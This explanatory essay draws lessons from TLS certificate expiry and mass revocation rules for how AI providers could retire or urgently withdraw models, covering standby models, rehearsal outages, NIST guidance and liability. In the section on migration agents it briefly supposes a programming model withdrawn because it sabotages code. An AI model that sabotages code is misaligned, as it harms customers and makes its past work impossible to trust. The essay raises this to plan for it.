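In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to make certificates expire much sooner. Twenty-five issuers and all four participating browser makers voted in favour, none voted against, and five issuers abstained (*Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates in the first two columns below. The other two assume that sites replace a certificate only when it expires, and that faults are discovered at random points in its life.

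| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Replacements a year | Average time until a faulty certificate expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 0.9 | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 1.8 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 3.7 | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 7.8 | 24 days |

The ballot mainly argues that the information in a certificate goes out of date and that revocation often fails to protect users. Browsers don't reliably find out that an issuer has revoked a certificate, but they reliably reject an expired one. The ballot mentions better automation only as an additional benefit. DigiCert put more weight on automation, arguing that shorter lifetimes would force large companies to automate, which free tools had not persuaded them to do.

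The Taiwanese issuer TWCA abstained because it considered the reduction from 100 to 47 days too drastic. *shorter certificates are coming* quotes its warning that sites unable to automate might give up encryption. If they did, a rule meant to make replacement easier could leave their visitors less safe.

The first reduction in certificate lifetimes took effect on schedule, according to *47-Day TLS Certificates*, a guide updated in November 2026. Its effect on emergencies is still unclear, partly because some older certificates remain valid until April 2027.

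### Whether models should expire sooner

AI providers already force customers to replace models by routinely retiring them, but with a median model lifespan of 14 months, customers get far less practice than they will with 47-day certificates. Shortening model lifespans to match would be a mistake because a new model, unlike a new certificate, may behave differently from the old one in thousands of small ways. If each migration took two weeks, as at Tursio, a company would spend about 3 per cent of its time migrating with a 14-month lifespan and 30 per cent with a 47-day one. The shorter lifespan would also expose the company's users to new regressions every seven weeks.

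Customers can get more frequent practice by running a second model alongside the first. A hospital with 200 emergency patients a day could also send 2 per cent of the nurses' notes to a standby model, without showing the nurses its scores. This would give the hospital about 120 comparisons a month and quickly show whether the standby had stopped working or changed its format. Like the fake values in GREASE, the extra requests would keep a rarely used path working.

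### Rehearsing a sudden withdrawal

In December 2024, after several late revocations by certificate issuers, Mozilla proposed testing the issuers on live websites. Once a year, each issuer would have had to revoke 30 randomly chosen certificates within five days, even though nothing was wrong with them (Wilson, 2024, *MRSP 3.0*).

Issuers objected that their contracts did not allow this and that customers might sue. Rowley called it breaking a working service in case its security might be compromised. Others thought customers would gamble on not being chosen. DigiCert had about 20 million valid certificates, so each would have had about a 1 in 670,000 chance of being chosen in a given year.

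Mike Shaver replied that small, controlled revocations would reveal problems before an emergency did. He wanted an outside body to make the random selection, because an issuer might redraw if a large or stubborn customer was selected, and those customers most needed testing.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) requires certificate issuers to keep a plan for mass revocation and test it every year. *Mass Revocation Incident Preparation and Testing Plan*, a template for such plans, allows the test to be a simulation or a discussion exercise. In October 2025 the Chinese issuer SHECA followed its own plan but still reported a delay in revoking 6,920 certificates.

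An AI provider could rehearse a retirement with short planned outages. In the two months before a shutdown, it might reject requests to the old model for ten minutes, then an hour, then a day, and return an error that gives the shutdown date. The outages would alert undeclared consumers, who would never see an email, while the provider could still restore the model.

An outage is more likely to affect programs that call the model often. A program that calls it every minute will certainly be affected by a one-hour outage, while one that runs once a month, at a random time, has only a 1 in 720 chance of being affected. For a day-long outage, that chance rises to 1 in 30. Some programs would also hide the failure from their users, as happened in Kim's study.

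Hospitals and similar customers would need to know in advance when an outage will happen so they could bring in extra staff. Wilson likewise advised issuers to notify customers whose certificates they had chosen for a drill. But customers who are warned of a drill and given a replacement don't have to notice the problem or produce the replacement themselves, so the drill doesn't test whether they can. Wilson therefore suggested sometimes requiring customers to create new encryption keys too, as they would after a widespread theft of keys.

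### Practising without any model

Moving to a standby model would not help if all the suitable models shared a fault. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers this possibility in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. NIST's *Manage*, part of the accompanying Playbook, recommends considering alternatives that don't use AI, including manual methods. It also suggests asking users how removing a system might harm them.

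NIST also calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely. The text reproduced by myctrl.tools advises removing a system, temporarily or permanently, if its risks exceed what the organisation can tolerate or if nobody can reduce them in time. It mentions redundant or backup systems as a way to limit the disruption. NIST's *Govern* says organisations should keep an inventory of their AI systems, record what each one depends on and what depends on it, and test their incident response plans.

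For the triage assistant, this would mean recording that the bed-management software reads the assistant's reasons and that managers use its scores to plan staffing. The hospital would then know what else would fail if it switched the assistant off. But nobody can record a dependency they don't know about, so an inventory works best together with planned outages. NIST also says that organisations may use as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they like. It is now revising the framework.

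*Decommission*, part of an Australian government standard for the government's own AI systems, treats planning, carrying out and documenting a shutdown as a separate stage in a system's life.

A hospital could keep its nurses able to score patients themselves by having each nurse work one shift a month without the assistant. These shifts would also produce scores that the model had not influenced, which would help the hospital find faults in the model. However, if the assistant is better than the nurses, some patients would receive worse care on those shifts. Asking nurses to give their own score before they see the assistant's would avoid most of this risk, but it would not give them practice at handling a complete outage.

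There is little evidence on how much practice people need. The doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still did nearly half their examinations without AI after the tool was introduced. If the tool caused the decline in their unaided work, regular practice did not prevent it. A hospital would therefore have to measure how well its nurses perform in the drills, as well as how often they take part.

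### AI agents that carry out migrations

AI agents could make switching models much faster. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reports that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about one hour in March 2025, and METR estimates that it now doubles every 3.6 months. The typical migration in Kim's study is far shorter than 27 hours. If Tursio's two weeks represent 80 hours of one person's work, models would reach 80-hour tasks in about six months at the current pace.

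METR's 27-hour figure comes from tasks whose answers a program can check. A migration is similar if the company has good tests, because an agent that fails can try again. Without such tests, which few developers in Kim's study mentioned, the company cannot tell whether the agent has succeeded.

Older tools for rewriting prompts gave mixed results at Verint. One from Amazon reduced Nova 2 Lite's accuracy on HotpotQA by about 3 points. Another made the model more accurate on Verint's own questions, but the gain did not carry over to HotpotQA, and the tool also raised the share of Verint's questions that the model declined to answer from 2.1 to 7.5 per cent. Tripathi and colleagues suggest having a language model rewrite the prompts that fail, but have not yet tested this. Current agents may do better, since they can run the tests themselves and correct their mistakes.

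A company risks ending up with code that only AI can maintain. Suppose an agent handles five model migrations in a row and adds a few workarounds each time. The staff approve the changes because the tests pass, and after five years nobody knows why half the instructions are there. The company can still change models in an afternoon, but it needs AI to do so.

If a provider suddenly withdraws a model because it sabotages code, customers may lose their programming agent just when they need it to move their other applications to another model. They would also have to doubt the migrations it had already done. A company can reduce these risks by keeping access to an agent from another provider and having its own staff write the acceptance tests. It could also have programmers occasionally migrate an application by hand, which would show whether they still understand the code.

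### Separate rules for routine and urgent withdrawal

Long notice makes a planned retirement more orderly, and Kim's data suggests that it reduces late migrations, though perhaps only slightly. But a provider can't give six months' notice if a model is hurting people now. Long notice can even make emergencies harder, because customers who always have six months to move may build systems that can't move faster. The same thing happened with certificates. Ballot SC081v3 points out that the 24-hour rule, which is as old as the Forum's requirements, implies that sites should always be able to replace a certificate within a day, but that many never prepared to do so.

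A provider could therefore publish two sets of rules, for example:

| | Routine retirement | Urgent withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Limited capacity or a better successor | Evidence of serious harm |
| Notice | Six months to a year, with a firm date | Hours or days |
| Replacement | Customers choose and test it after the announcement | Customers have already tested a standby |
| Extensions | Possible, with a fixed end date | Only for customers on a list agreed in advance |

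OpenAI's policy already allows a faster timeline for safety reasons. The rules in the table would add a duty to prepare for it. Customers with important applications might have to run on their standby model one day a year. A regulator could approve the standby together with the main model, perhaps through a predetermined change control plan, so an urgent switch would not wait for a new approval.

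The provider would also have to decide which faults count as urgent. The certificate rules set deadlines of 24 hours or five days, depending on the type of fault, but they put the missing underscore in the same category as much more dangerous mistakes. This strictness makes it harder for issuers to make excuses, but it also forces disruption that may do more harm than the fault, which is why Alegeus had a sympathetic case. Rules based on the severity of the harm would suit AI better, but a provider under pressure from customers could use them to classify a serious fault as minor. An outside body could make that decision instead.

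If the evidence is uncertain, a provider might add a filter and investigate for a fixed number of days. The filter should have an end date, after which the provider must either withdraw the model or publish its reasons for keeping it. Without an end date, the provider may leave the filter in place instead of fixing the model.

Redundancy can prevent some emergencies. Ryan Dickson, who works on Chrome's certificate programme, suggested that issuers check each domain in three independent ways. If one method later proved faulty, the other two would still support the certificate, and the issuer might not have to revoke it. Similarly, a hospital that had two different models score every patient could ignore a faulty one and use the other, as long as the models did not share the fault.

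### Who pays for an urgent withdrawal

When DigiCert revoked its certificates, its customers did much of the work of replacing them. According to heise, a large German telecommunications company ordered extra weekend shifts to replace several thousand. Alegeus objected to bearing such costs for someone else's mistake, and an AI provider's customers could make the same complaint.

Making the provider pay for all the disruption from a withdrawal could encourage it to keep a dangerous model running, even though the rule seems fair. Suppose another week of service would cause €7 million of harm to patients, while a sudden withdrawal would cost the hospitals €3 million. If the provider has to compensate only the hospitals, it saves €3 million by waiting. If it is also liable for the harm to patients, waiting costs it €7 million instead of €3 million, so it has a reason to withdraw the model. This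 liability works only if patients can show that the model harmed them, which is difficult when the fault is subtle.

Full compensation would also give the hospitals less reason to prepare. A contract could limit the payment to what a hospital with a tested standby would have lost. If a sudden withdrawal costs a prepared hospital €10,000 and an unprepared one €100,000, each would receive €10,000. The hospitals would still have to pay for the standby and the drills, and a small public hospital might need government money for this.

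Contracts can also state that the provider may withdraw a model immediately for safety reasons. DigiCert's terms already allowed it to revoke certificates without notice, but Alegeus obtained its court order within 21 hours of DigiCert's warning to customers. In the discussion of Rowley's report, one participant proposed that DigiCert refuse future certificates to any customer who used the courts in this way. DigiCert declined, saying it did not think it could restrict people's right to use the legal system.
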